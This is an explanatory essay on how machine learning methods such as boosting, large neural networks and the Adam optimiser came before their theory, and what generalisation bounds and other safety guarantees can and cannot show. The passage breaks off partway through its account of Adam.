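# How often machine learning practice runs ahead of theory, and what that means for safety guarantees

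## Theory, explanation and guarantee in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which developers fit a program to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Most of what people now call AI, including the language models behind chatbots, consists of neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers found many of the methods for building these networks by trial and error. Mathematical explanations of why the methods work have often come years later, and some early ones turned out to be wrong. This matters for safety because any claim that a system is safe relies on some kind of knowledge about how it behaves, and different kinds of knowledge can support very different claims.

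### Training a network

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. To set them, a developer first needs a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, which is the loss. Training is a search for parameters that make the loss small, and the usual search method is gradient descent. At each step the computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly (the gradient), then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step:

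new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

For example, a model with one parameter, θ, might predict y as θ times x and have one training example, x = 2 and y = 6. If the loss is the squared error, (2θ − 6)², it reaches zero at θ = 3. At θ = 0, the loss is 36 and the gradient is −24. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step moves θ to 1.2 and the loss drops to about 13. The second step moves θ to 1.92 and the loss falls below 5. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step overshoots to 7.2, the loss rises to about 71, and every later step lands farther from 3.

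A large language model has billions of parameters where this toy has one. The toy's loss is convex, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill always leads to the bottom. A neural network's loss has many valleys and ridges, and no general theorem guarantees that small downhill steps will reach the lowest point. In practice they usually reach a point that is low enough. Developers must also choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. They mostly do this by trying several values.

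A low loss on the training examples is little evidence that a network will do well on new ones, since a big enough network can memorise the examples. Developers therefore hold some data back from training, called the test data, and measure performance on it. Performing well on data not used in training is called generalisation. The test data normally come from the same source as the training data, so a good test score gives no assurance that the network will perform well when the data it meets in use differ from the training data, which researchers call a distribution shift.

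*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by fourteen researchers, points out that the workings of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks) are open to inspection. The rule for updating the network's parameters is explicit, and an experimenter can record every parameter and gradient at every step. The paper argues that complexity is the obstacle to a theory, because millions of simple updates interact with one another and with data whose structure nobody can write down.

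### Three things that "theory" can mean

A guarantee is a proved statement that a property holds whenever stated assumptions hold. For example, a standard theorem covers gradient descent on convex losses that have a lowest point and whose curvature never exceeds some number C. If the learning rate is at most 1/C, the method gets as close to the lowest loss as desired, within a number of steps that a formula gives in advance. The toy example above has a curvature of 8 everywhere, so the theorem covers any learning rate up to 0.125. Slightly higher rates also work in that example, but this theorem does not cover them. The theorem does not apply to neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

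Many guarantees are worst-case results, which cover every input their assumptions allow, while average-case results cover typical inputs. Because worst-case results must also cover unusual inputs, the limits they give can be very loose. For example, an upper limit of 300% on an error rate is true but uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous.

An explanation of why a method works can be wrong even though the method works. Aeroplanes flew while students were wrongly taught that a wing produces lift because air passing over its curved top has farther to go and must speed up to rejoin the air below. Researchers can test an explanation by changing the part of the method that supposedly causes the effect and checking whether the effect disappears.

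An empirical regularity is a pattern that people have measured repeatedly but cannot yet derive from an accepted theory. Simon and colleagues list the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm among those in physics and chemistry that began as empirical regularities. The best-known example in machine learning is that loss falls smoothly as developers add data, parameters and computing power. A regularity can support very good predictions within the range where people have measured it, but they can't tell from the regularity alone where it will stop holding.

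### The alchemy dispute

The participants in the field's most famous quarrel about theory did not distinguish these senses. In December 2017, NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now named NeurIPS, gave Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht its "test of time" award, which honours an older paper of lasting influence. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi called machine learning "alchemy", a practice full of tricks that worked and that nobody understood.

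The two then clarified what they wanted in a post, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They had used "alchemy" to describe a method that gets practical results, and by "rigour" they had mostly meant better experiments. The words "theorem" and "theory" barely came up in the talk. They complained that experiment had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until something worked. They wanted controlled experiments that isolate a cause, as in physics.

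The post revisits one of the talk's three examples of unstable training, in which a change in how software rounded numbers seemed to upset the learning method itself. A colleague found that the cause was an ordinary bug in which the software rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, causing divisions by zero. Rahimi and Recht also observed that practitioners adjust network designs until gradient descent can fit them. As a result, a method that lowers the training loss faster may do worse on test data, and nobody can fully explain gradient descent without considering the networks that people chose to suit it.

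In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. LeCun argued that engineering artefacts have "almost always" preceded the theory of them, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also argued that the attitude behind the talk had already done damage. By his account, the field dropped neural networks "for over 10 years" because they had no guarantee of convergence, and favoured convex methods with proofs, despite ample evidence that networks worked. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. The reply was also partly personal, since its list of provable but inferior methods included "random feature methods", the subject of the paper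 that had just won the award.

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi argued that the problem was pedagogy, not a lack of theory. In his view, experts discuss whole models rather than small building blocks, so their work looks like magic to newcomers. Simple experiments and theorems would let others learn what the experts know.

The two sides were closer than the tone suggests. LeCun was mainly resisting a demand for guarantees, while Rahimi and Recht were mainly asking for explanations that somebody had tested. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives much the same history of the lost decade as LeCun does. It reports that successful demonstrations of the key ideas go back decades, but non-convex losses kept most of them outside developed theory, and convex methods were almost completely dominant. That dominance ended, according to the paper, when shared benchmark problems,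 mostly in image recognition, made it possible to show clearly that networks were better. Careful measurement of this kind is a large part of what Rahimi and Recht were asking for. Slow computers and small datasets, which LeCun's reply leaves out, probably also account for some of the neglect.

Statisticians had a similar dispute earlier, and Breiman took LeCun's side sixteen years before him. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Breiman argued that statisticians were committed almost exclusively to models that assume how the data arose, and that this commitment had led to "irrelevant theory" and "questionable conclusions". Meanwhile, methods that treated the process that produced the data as unknown had developed quickly in other fields.

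The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* argues that someone who wants to understand machine learning, and not just find a method that works, does well to start with the cases that are easiest to analyse and work outwards. It accepts that nobody should hold back a useful method because it lacks a theorem. Rahimi and several colleagues followed up in 2018 with concrete procedures, which Live Science's *Google AI Expert* describes. They suggested breaking a new algorithm into its parts, deleting them one at a time to see whether it still works, and running basic sanity tests on the results.

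### Steam engines and aeroplanes

LeCun listed examples for his first claim but gave no dates. The history of the steam engine supports the claim well. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from a coal mine in 1712, and James Watt patented the separate condenser, which saved a great deal of fuel, in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first general analysis of how much work heat can yield in 1824, more than a century after Newcomen's engine, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson put thermodynamics into its lasting form around 1850. Carnot's explanation was also partly wrong, since it treated heat as a fluid that cannot be created or destroyed. His central result, that the temperatures between which an engine works limit its efficiency, still held after physicists abandoned the fluid theory.

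The aeroplane is a less clear example of practice preceding theory, because the two arrived within a few years of each other. Martin Kutta published a calculation of the lift on a curved wing in 1902, and the Wright brothers flew in December 1903 without using it. Most of the theory came later. Ludwig Prandtl explained in 1904 how a thin layer of air at the surface produces drag, and his usable theory of whole wings appeared only at the end of the First World War. The Wrights relied instead on systematic experiments. When their gliders produced less lift than published tables implied, they built a wind tunnel in 1901 and compared dozens of small wing shapes under controlled conditions.

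Other entries on the list depend on which theory LeCun paired with each invention. Radio preceded information theory, which dates from 1948, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves from equations in the 1860s, long before anyone sent a signal with them. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computing machine on paper in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. "Almost always" is too strong, but it would be fair to say that inventions often precede their theory, sometimes by a century.

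### The position in 2026

In a paper published in April 2026, Simon and colleagues use the same two analogies but draw a more hopeful lesson, since steam engines prompted a theory that went on to explain far more than engines. They concede much of the 2017 criticism, writing that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning and that the training of large models is still "more alchemy than science". But they think a theory is on its way, which they propose to call learning mechanics, and they offer five kinds of evidence for this view.

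Some simplified networks have exact solutions. A deep network without its nonlinear operations can represent only straight-line relationships, but it still learns in a complicated way because its layers multiply one another. Under special starting conditions, mathematicians can solve its training completely, and the solution shows that it learns the strongest patterns in the data before weaker ones. Realistic networks often learn simple things first too. A different simplification treats a network as if its output changed in proportion to changes in its parameters. This version predicts test error accurately in some settings, but it tends to overstate how much data real networks need because it leaves out how they build new internal features.

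Another kind of evidence comes from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, which yields two regimes. In the "lazy" regime, the parameters barely move, although the output changes a lot. In the "rich" regime, the internal features reorganise around the task. Finite networks show the same split. In one experiment that the paper reproduces, a network of 200 neurons was in the rich regime when the researchers multiplied its output by 0.1 and in the lazy regime when they multiplied it by 30. In the lazy case, the loss fell while the parameters hardly changed.

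The remaining evidence is more empirical. It includes regularities, such as the scaling of loss with size, and rules for adjusting hyperparameters, some of which carry settings from narrow networks to wide ones. It also includes unexpected similarities between systems. For example, image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their claim that large models converge on similar internal representations is shakier, because the amount of similarity depends on how it is measured.

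They list many gaps in the theory. Nobody has a general solvable model of a network that is nonlinear in both its parameters and its data. No framework reliably predicts, from the data and the design, how fast the loss will fall with scale. Researchers also lack an adequate mathematical description of natural data, an agreed definition of a "feature", and a settled explanation of why some training methods beat others. They expect answers to such questions within about a decade.

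Simon and colleagues also respond to sceptics. They answer the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory by arguing that modern networks are recent, that far more people now study them, and that other sciences took decades as well. They answer the objection that language models are too complicated by arguing that theories of small pieces can be useful long before anyone explains the whole. Some critics want a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues want both. Others say that what matters is a model's high-level behaviour, which is far above the level of parameters. In response, the paper proposes a division of labour in which learning mechanics is the physics of networks, the study of their internal mechanisms is the biology, and the study of their behaviour is the psychology. Some expect AI to work out the theory first, and Simon and colleagues reply that theory is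 useful already, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI, and that human oversight needs a theory humans can read. The claim about breakthroughs is a forecast about AI's research ability and is weak support for a ten-year programme, but the claim about oversight doesn't depend on that forecast.

In a 2023 interview for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, the researcher Zachary Lipton judged that theory had not caught up even with the deep learning of 2014, at least not enough to guide practitioners reliably. In *Quick paper review*, a critic on the forum LessWrong called the paper's applications weak for such a confident title. The critic said the research had mostly explained known results after the fact, except for rules on scaling hyperparameters, which engineers could have found by experiment or from a toy model. A more sympathetic reader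 who works in the area, writing in *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, likes the programme but has not yet seen a satisfying theory of data. The critic's complaint about usefulness seems right for now, though the paper's claim is about what the theory can become.

The kind of theory being proposed matters for safety. Simon and colleagues want accurate average-case predictions rather than worst-case bounds, and they want to predict coarse totals rather than what a particular network has learned. They hope this will give safety work a rigorous foundation. Even if they fully succeed, the theory would consist mainly of tested explanations, and proving that a given system never does a given thing would be a separate task.

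### The missing count

Nobody appears to have tested LeCun's "almost always" by counting cases in machine learning. The nearest figures measure other things. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and found that 92% were empirical. The theoretical share fell from about 10% in 2014 to 6% in 2024. These figures show what researchers publish, not whether a given method came before its theory. *CausalCite* (2023) compares 72 papers that won test-of-time awards with ten ordinary papers for each, but does so to check a measure of influence. There is also little historical work from which to make a count. According to *The Missing Interdiscipline*, an essay on the history of machine learning, the field still too often neglects that history.

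Older attempts in other fields suggest that a count of how often practice runs ahead of theory would be hard to trust. In *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson reported on a 1960s American study that compared new weapons systems with ones 10 to 20 years older and traced the innovations behind the improvement. The study classed 91% of them as technology and 9% as science, and credited 0.3% to research with no practical aim. A rival study, TRACES, looked further back and found early science much more important, so the answer depends heavily on the period chosen. According to a comparison in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), the two studies differed in the period they covered, the innovations they chose and the way they classified research.

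Famous cases can't show how often practice runs ahead of theory, because methods that work are more likely to become famous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers try 1,000 tricks with no theory behind them and 10 work, while theorists propose 20 methods and 5 work. A list of famous methods would leave out the 990 failed tricks and show practice ahead by two to one, even though a method from theory was 25 times as likely to work. Methods that work for no known reason also make better stories than methods that work as predicted, which distorts the list further.

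Individual cases can show how theory and practice diverge. For any method, we can ask whether the method or the theory came first, whether the first explanation held up, whether the method kept working regardless, and what any proof assumed.

### Boosting, a method that began as a theorem

Boosting is a good first test case because it runs against LeCun's pattern. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked a purely theoretical question: if a learning procedure always produces a rule slightly better than a coin toss, however the examples are weighted, can it be turned into a procedure that is as accurate as desired? Robert Schapire proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990) that it can, and his proof showed how to do it. Yoav Freund and Schapire developed a practical version, AdaBoost, in the mid-1990s.

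AdaBoost starts by giving every training example the same weight. A simple learner then finds a rule, such as "classify as spam if the message contains this word". The algorithm raises the weight of the examples that the rule got wrong and lowers the weight of the others, and the learner finds a new rule that does well on the reweighted set. After T rounds, the algorithm combines the rules in a weighted vote, in which the more accurate rules count for more.

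If each rule's weighted error is at most ½ − γ, so that it beats a coin toss by at least γ, each round of the algorithm multiplies an upper bound on the training error by at most √(1 − 4γ²), which is at most exp(−2γ²). After T rounds the training error is therefore at most exp(−2γ²T). With 1,000 training examples and γ = 0.1, which allows a weighted error of up to 40%, a single mistake makes the training error 1/1,000, so any error below that must be zero. The bound falls below 1/1,000 once T exceeds ln(1,000)/0.02, about 345.4, so 346 rounds are enough to classify every training example correctly.

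The proof assumes that the edge persists through every reweighting. Unusually, a developer can check this assumption while the algorithm runs, because the algorithm computes the weighted error in each round. The bound covers only training error. For new data, Freund and Schapire's first analysis added a penalty that grew with the number of rounds, which suggested that boosting for too many rounds would harm generalisation.

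In boosting, test error often keeps falling after training error reaches zero. In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee described a letter-recognition task on which training error reached zero after five rounds. Test error was 8.4% at that point, 3.3% after 100 rounds and 3.1% after 1,000. They attributed the improvement to margins. An example's margin is the weighted share of votes for the right answer minus the share for wrong ones, so it measures how decisive the vote was. Further rounds kept widening the margins after training error reached zero, and they proved a bound on test error that depends on the margins and not on the number of rounds.

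Leo Breiman tested the margin explanation directly in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999), using a variant of boosting designed to make the smallest margin as large as possible. The variant produced larger margins than AdaBoost but did worse on test data, which seemed to refute the explanation. Breiman had tried to keep the rules equally complex by fixing the size of the decision trees, but Lev Reyzin and Schapire reran the comparison in 2006 and found that the variant was choosing deeper trees. This made the comparison flawed, because the margin bound also depends on complexity. When they used the simplest possible trees, which split the data only once, the variant's smallest margin was still larger, but AdaBoost had better margins across the examples as a whole and a lower test error. The results were consistent with a weaker form of the margin explanation, in which the whole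 distribution of margins matters and the smallest margin is a poor guide to test error.

The bound on training error needed no revision throughout this argument, and engineers kept using the method. Boosted decision trees, which descend from AdaBoost, are still a standard choice for tabular data.

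## Why large networks predict well on new data

Neural networks raise the same puzzle as AdaBoost, on a much larger scale. They can fit every training example and still do well on new ones, even though many have far more parameters than examples. Classical learning theory led people to expect such models to do poorly on new data. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns, while one with too many also fits random quirks in its training data. Test error should therefore follow a U-shaped curve as models grow. One standard textbook warned that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

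### The simplest bound

Suppose someone fixes a single model before seeing any data, then measures its error rate on n independent examples from some source. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²).

Training breaks the condition that the model came first. It searches a huge set of models, H, for one that fits the examples, and some models in H will fit them by luck. To be safe, the theorist asks that no model in H be misleading. The chance that at least one of them misleads by t or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, |H| × exp(−2nt²), where |H| is the number of models. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds for every model in H at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

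true error − training error ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with one million 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 14.9, or 1,490 percentage points, which is a vacuous bound. If 1,000 bits are enough to describe the model in a language chosen beforehand, ln|H| is about 693 and the gap is at most about 0.08.

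The same formula explains why test data are so useful. A finished network is a single model chosen without using the test data, so ln|H| is zero, and 10,000 test examples limit the gap to about 0.012. That is already a good guarantee for a developer who only wants to know how the network will do on more data of the same kind. Bounds computed from training data are interesting mainly because a tight one would point to the property that makes the network generalise.

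Later theories replaced the count of models with subtler measures of flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the models in H can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best model in H can match random labels.

### Networks that memorise noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how flexible real networks are. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then trained them again with every label replaced by a random one. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

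One network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on its training images whether their labels were true or random. On test images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, chance level, after training on the random ones. The researchers used the same network and hyperparameters both times, and the random labels made training only modestly slower. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection with 1,000 classes, another network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

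*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment rules out the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of H. If the reachable part were simple, the gap between training and test error would be small even on random labels. Test error on random labels has to be high, so training error would also be high, but it was close to zero. For the same reason, the Rademacher complexity of these networks is near its maximum, and the bound that depends on it is vacuous.

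Another possible explanation was regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated fits. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the two they had used on this network, its test accuracy fell from 89.05% to 85.75%, so regularisation helped but was not the main reason the network predicted well. With the same network and procedure, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points on true labels and 90 on random ones. An adequate explanation must therefore also take the data into account.

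### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that test error can fall a second time as models grow past the U, a pattern they called double descent. They trained models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using a simplified network whose first layer was random and fixed. Test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model was just large enough to fit every example and was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell again and ended up lower than at the bottom of the U. An ordinary two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits behaved similarly, with its peak near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden neurons.

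They also proposed an explanation. At the peak, essentially one setting of the model fits the data, and its curve has to bend sharply to pass through every point. Beyond the peak, many settings fit, and their procedure selected the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to give a smooth curve. In an illustration with ten data points, the size of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000.

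In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the pattern in modern image networks and in transformers, the design behind language models. The peak in test error was clearest when they deliberately mislabelled some of the training data. With clean labels, test error only levelled off on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, but it still peaked on the harder CIFAR-100. Test error could also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. More training data sometimes made models worse. On a German-to-English translation task, some transformers did worse with 18,000 sentences than with 4,000, because the larger dataset moved the peak to models of their size.

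Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that predictions on new data can get worse when the number of training examples is close to the largest number that the training procedure can fit almost perfectly. They had no principled way to define "almost", and they could not say how wide the affected range would be. For deep networks, double descent is therefore an empirical regularity with a plausible mechanism. Theorists have derived it mathematically for linear models.

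Double descent has limited practical importance. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and common training practices such as stopping early can remove it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it to physicists' 1989 work on simple networks. Still, double descent showed that the textbook warning does not hold as a general rule.

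### Why one family of bounds fails

After the random-label experiment, many theorists tried to repair the classical approach by restricting H to the networks that training reaches. One way was to limit how far the parameters move from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that two such bounds got worse as the training set grew. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, updating the parameters after every example. At the rates they measured, ten times as much data cut the test error by roughly 60% and made the bounds almost five times larger. The bounds behaved better when each update used more examples.

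They then argued that the fault lay in the shared technique, uniform convergence, which requires measured and true error to be close for all the models in H at once. In one experiment, they trained a network with 100,000 hidden neurons to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. The network's test error was low and fell as the training data grew. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label to match, and the network got all of these new points wrong.

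This makes the technique fail because the altered dataset, on its own, is statistically identical to a fresh random sample. A uniform convergence bound can ignore a small fraction of possible datasets, but it must ignore the same datasets for every network, so it cannot exclude each network's own bad dataset. It therefore has to cover a case where the measured error is 100% and the true error is close to zero, so the bound must be nearly 100%. Shrinking H does not help, even if every network left in it generalises well. Nagarajan and Kolter proved the whole argument for a simple linear classifier.

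They suspect that real networks draw a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny kinks around the training points, and that these kinks hardly affect test error. Their result covers particular settings, and they note that uniform convergence might still work for training with explicit regularisation.

### Flat minima

One older explanation, developed by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1997, is that training settles in wide, flat valleys of the loss. In a flat valley the parameters can change a little without raising the loss, so a rough description of them is enough. The network is then simple in the same sense as the 1,000-bit model above.

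Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the usual measures of flatness can change when a network's weights change, even if its outputs don't. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a, replace negative results with zero, and multiply by b. With one training example, x = 1 and y = 1, the squared error is (ab − 1)². Setting a = b = 1 fits perfectly, and the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss) is 4. Setting a = 10 and b = 0.1 gives the same output for every input, but the sharpness is about 200. The two versions generalise identically, so sharpness alone can't determine how well a network generalises.

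The objection defeats the definition, but the correlation between sharpness and test performance still needs explaining. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a comparison of more than 40 proposed measures in which those based on sharpness best predicted test performance. It also notes that training methods designed to find flat minima improve results on various tasks.

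Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer networks and found that whether flatness implies good generalisation depends on the data and the network's design. In some settings, it provably does. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and methods that optimise for flatness fail. In a third group of settings, some of the flattest networks generalise badly but these methods still succeed, so they must work for some other reason.

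*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that networks trained on large datasets probably look sharp when measured on smaller datasets. In its experiments on high-dimensional problems, these networks outperformed every flat minimum the researchers found, which suggests that flatness is at best part of the explanation.

### Infinitely wide networks

In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler offered an account that came with proofs. It covers very wide networks in the "lazy" regime, where the parameters move so little that a straight-line approximation describes the output well:

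f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the list of starting parameters, and ∇f measures how the output responds to each of them. Although the output is still a complicated function of the input x, it is now linear in the parameters. The squared loss is therefore convex, and theorists can prove that gradient descent fits the training data. What the network learns depends on the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀), which measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing the gradients of the output at the starting parameters.

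The weakness is that this measure of similarity stays fixed during training, while real networks learn their own measure. Wilson gives the example of predicting the angle of a face in a photograph. Two faces at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network can learn to represent them similarly. It can then predict an angle of 60 degrees after training only on angles far from 60 degrees, whereas a method that compares raw pixels needs examples close to 60.

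In 2019 Sanjeev Arora, Simon Du and colleagues computed the exact kernel for an infinitely wide image network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 77%, roughly six points below that of the corresponding finite network. The theorems are correct, but much of the advantage of practical networks seems to come from the "rich" regime, which the theorems do not cover.

### A preference for simple functions

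According to most current explanations, networks tend to learn simple functions out of all those that fit the data. Researchers call such a tendency an implicit bias when nobody built it in deliberately. For example, Zhang and colleagues described how gradient descent converges to a solution with small coefficients in linear models.

Researchers disagree about the source of the bias in deep networks. Many credited stochastic gradient descent, the usual version of gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports the belief that the bias of training algorithms also produces double descent. Wilson thinks the random batches matter much less. In one experiment Wilson cites, gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well. In another, researchers drew parameters at random until some fit the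 data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with stochastic gradient descent.

If guessing parameter settings at random works, most of the settings that fit the data must also generalise reasonably well, so the preference for simplicity comes largely from the network itself. But guessing is feasible only on small problems, and the evidence for large networks is less direct. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) counts the directions in parameter space along which the loss has appreciable curvature, to estimate how many parameters the data determine. Once training loss is near zero, this count falls as networks grow, and it tracks test performance closely.

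Wilson also reproduces the main puzzle with a polynomial instead of a neural network. At degree 150, the polynomial has enough freedom to fit pure noise. If the training penalty on each coefficient doubles with each higher power, the polynomial uses high powers only when lower ones cannot fit the data. It then fits smooth data with a smooth curve but still fits noise perfectly, much as the networks in the random-label experiment did.

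### Bounds from compression

This preference for simplicity also leads to better bounds. The simple bound divided the permitted failure probability δ equally among the models in H. A theorist can instead give model h the share P(h) × δ, as long as the weights P(h) sum to at most 1 and do not depend on the training data. The same derivation then gives a bound with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|. If P(h) halves with every extra bit in the model's description, a network that compresses to a small file gets a small bound, however many other networks were possible. PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the 1990s, extend the idea from single models to random choices among many good ones.

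Compression bounds can distinguish real learning from memorisation. Storing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them cannot normally be compressed below that size. The formula then gives a gap of 107%. A network that learned real patterns may be much more compressible. Wilson cites a 2022 result that guarantees, with at least 95% probability, an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

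In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first informative bounds for language models. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, with a method that forced it to be highly compressible. The table compares the result with an ordinary GPT-2. A token is a word or part of a word, and fewer bits per token mean better predictions.

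| | Compressed model | Ordinary model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed limit on next-token error | 96.41% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Guaranteed limit on bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Measured bits per token on held-out text | 10.53 | 4.35 | – |

The model with the useful guarantee was much worse than the other. A score of 4.35 bits is like choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, while 10.53 is like choosing among about 1,500, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) improved on this by counting each token as a data point, instead of each document as the earlier work had done. With many more data points, the models needed much less compression. The bounds were informative for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters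 and writes fluently.

Nagarajan and Kolter's objection still applies despite these successes, because PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous in their examples. In their linear example, deleting the noisy part of the classifier produces a simpler one with a good bound, but they prove that no such bound extends to the original. A guarantee for a compressed network may therefore explain little about the network it came from. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, which is a reasonable answer for image classifiers but not for the compressed GPT-2.

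### Whether the question is still open

Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". In Wilson's view, simple models also show double descent and fit noise, and decades-old bounds can describe both behaviours. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still call the field's understanding "primitive" and argue that networks generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain.

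A compression bound shows that a network generalises if it fits the data and compresses well. It does not explain why training on natural data produces compressible networks, or why larger ones often compress better. Wilson calls the second question open, and Lotfi and colleagues also describe the mechanism as unclear. Wilson seems right that none of this contradicts the older mathematics, but a theory that could predict a network's test error from its design and data would have to answer both questions. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) continues the work on compression, and *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the subject to diffusion models, which many image generators use.

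The classical theorems still hold. An upper bound of 1,490 percentage points on the gap between training and test accuracy is consistent with both the 14 points Zhang and colleagues measured on true labels and the 90 they measured on random ones. It was a mistake to treat the lack of a useful bound as a prediction that large networks would fail, and it would be equally wrong to treat it as a sign that a network will work.

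### Data unlike the training data

All of these bounds assume that new data come from the same source as the training data. They extend to a different source only if there is a known limit on how much the two sources differ. If no kind of input becomes more than c times as common, the average error can grow by a factor of at most c. With c = 10, a guarantee of at most 1% error becomes at most 10%, and the 16.6% guarantee for CIFAR-10 becomes 166%, which is useless because error rates cannot exceed 100%. If the new source contains inputs that the old one could never produce, no value of c is large enough. Even when the source stays the same, a 1% limit on average error allows a network to fail every time on a kind of input that makes up 1% of the data.

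In a separate line of theory, Shai Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2010 that a model's error on a new source of data is at most its error on the old source plus two terms. The first measures the difference between the two sources that models in H can detect, and the second is the lowest combined error that a single model could achieve on both. Estimating the first requires examples from the new source, and checking the second generally requires labels for those examples. Wilson notes that researchers have derived informative bounds for a network's performance on quite different problems, even different types of data, but a bound of this kind still requires examples of the new problem.

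Lotfi and colleagues leave generalisation beyond the training distribution to future work. They suggest that a preference for simplicity may help to explain it, since language models favour simple number sequences that they never saw in training, but this does not yet provide a guarantee. Users of a deployed language model can type anything, so its developer can't determine the value of c in advance.

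## Gradient descent and the Adam optimiser

A generalisation bound is only useful once training has brought the loss down. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. For language models, the usual choice has been Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014 with a proof that it converges. Other researchers later found an error in the proof and a simple problem on which Adam fails, but developers kept using the method and it kept working.

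### How Adam works

Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for every parameter. Adam adjusts the step for each parameter separately, using two running averages, m and v, which both start at zero. If g is a parameter's gradient on the current batch of examples, step t goes as follows:

1. Update the average gradient: m = β₁ × (old m) + (1 − β₁) × g.
2. Update the average squared gradient: v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) × g².
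3. Correct both averages for having started at zero: m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ).
4. Move the parameter: new θ = old θ − η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The usual defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m mostly reflects about the last ten gradients and v about the last thousand.

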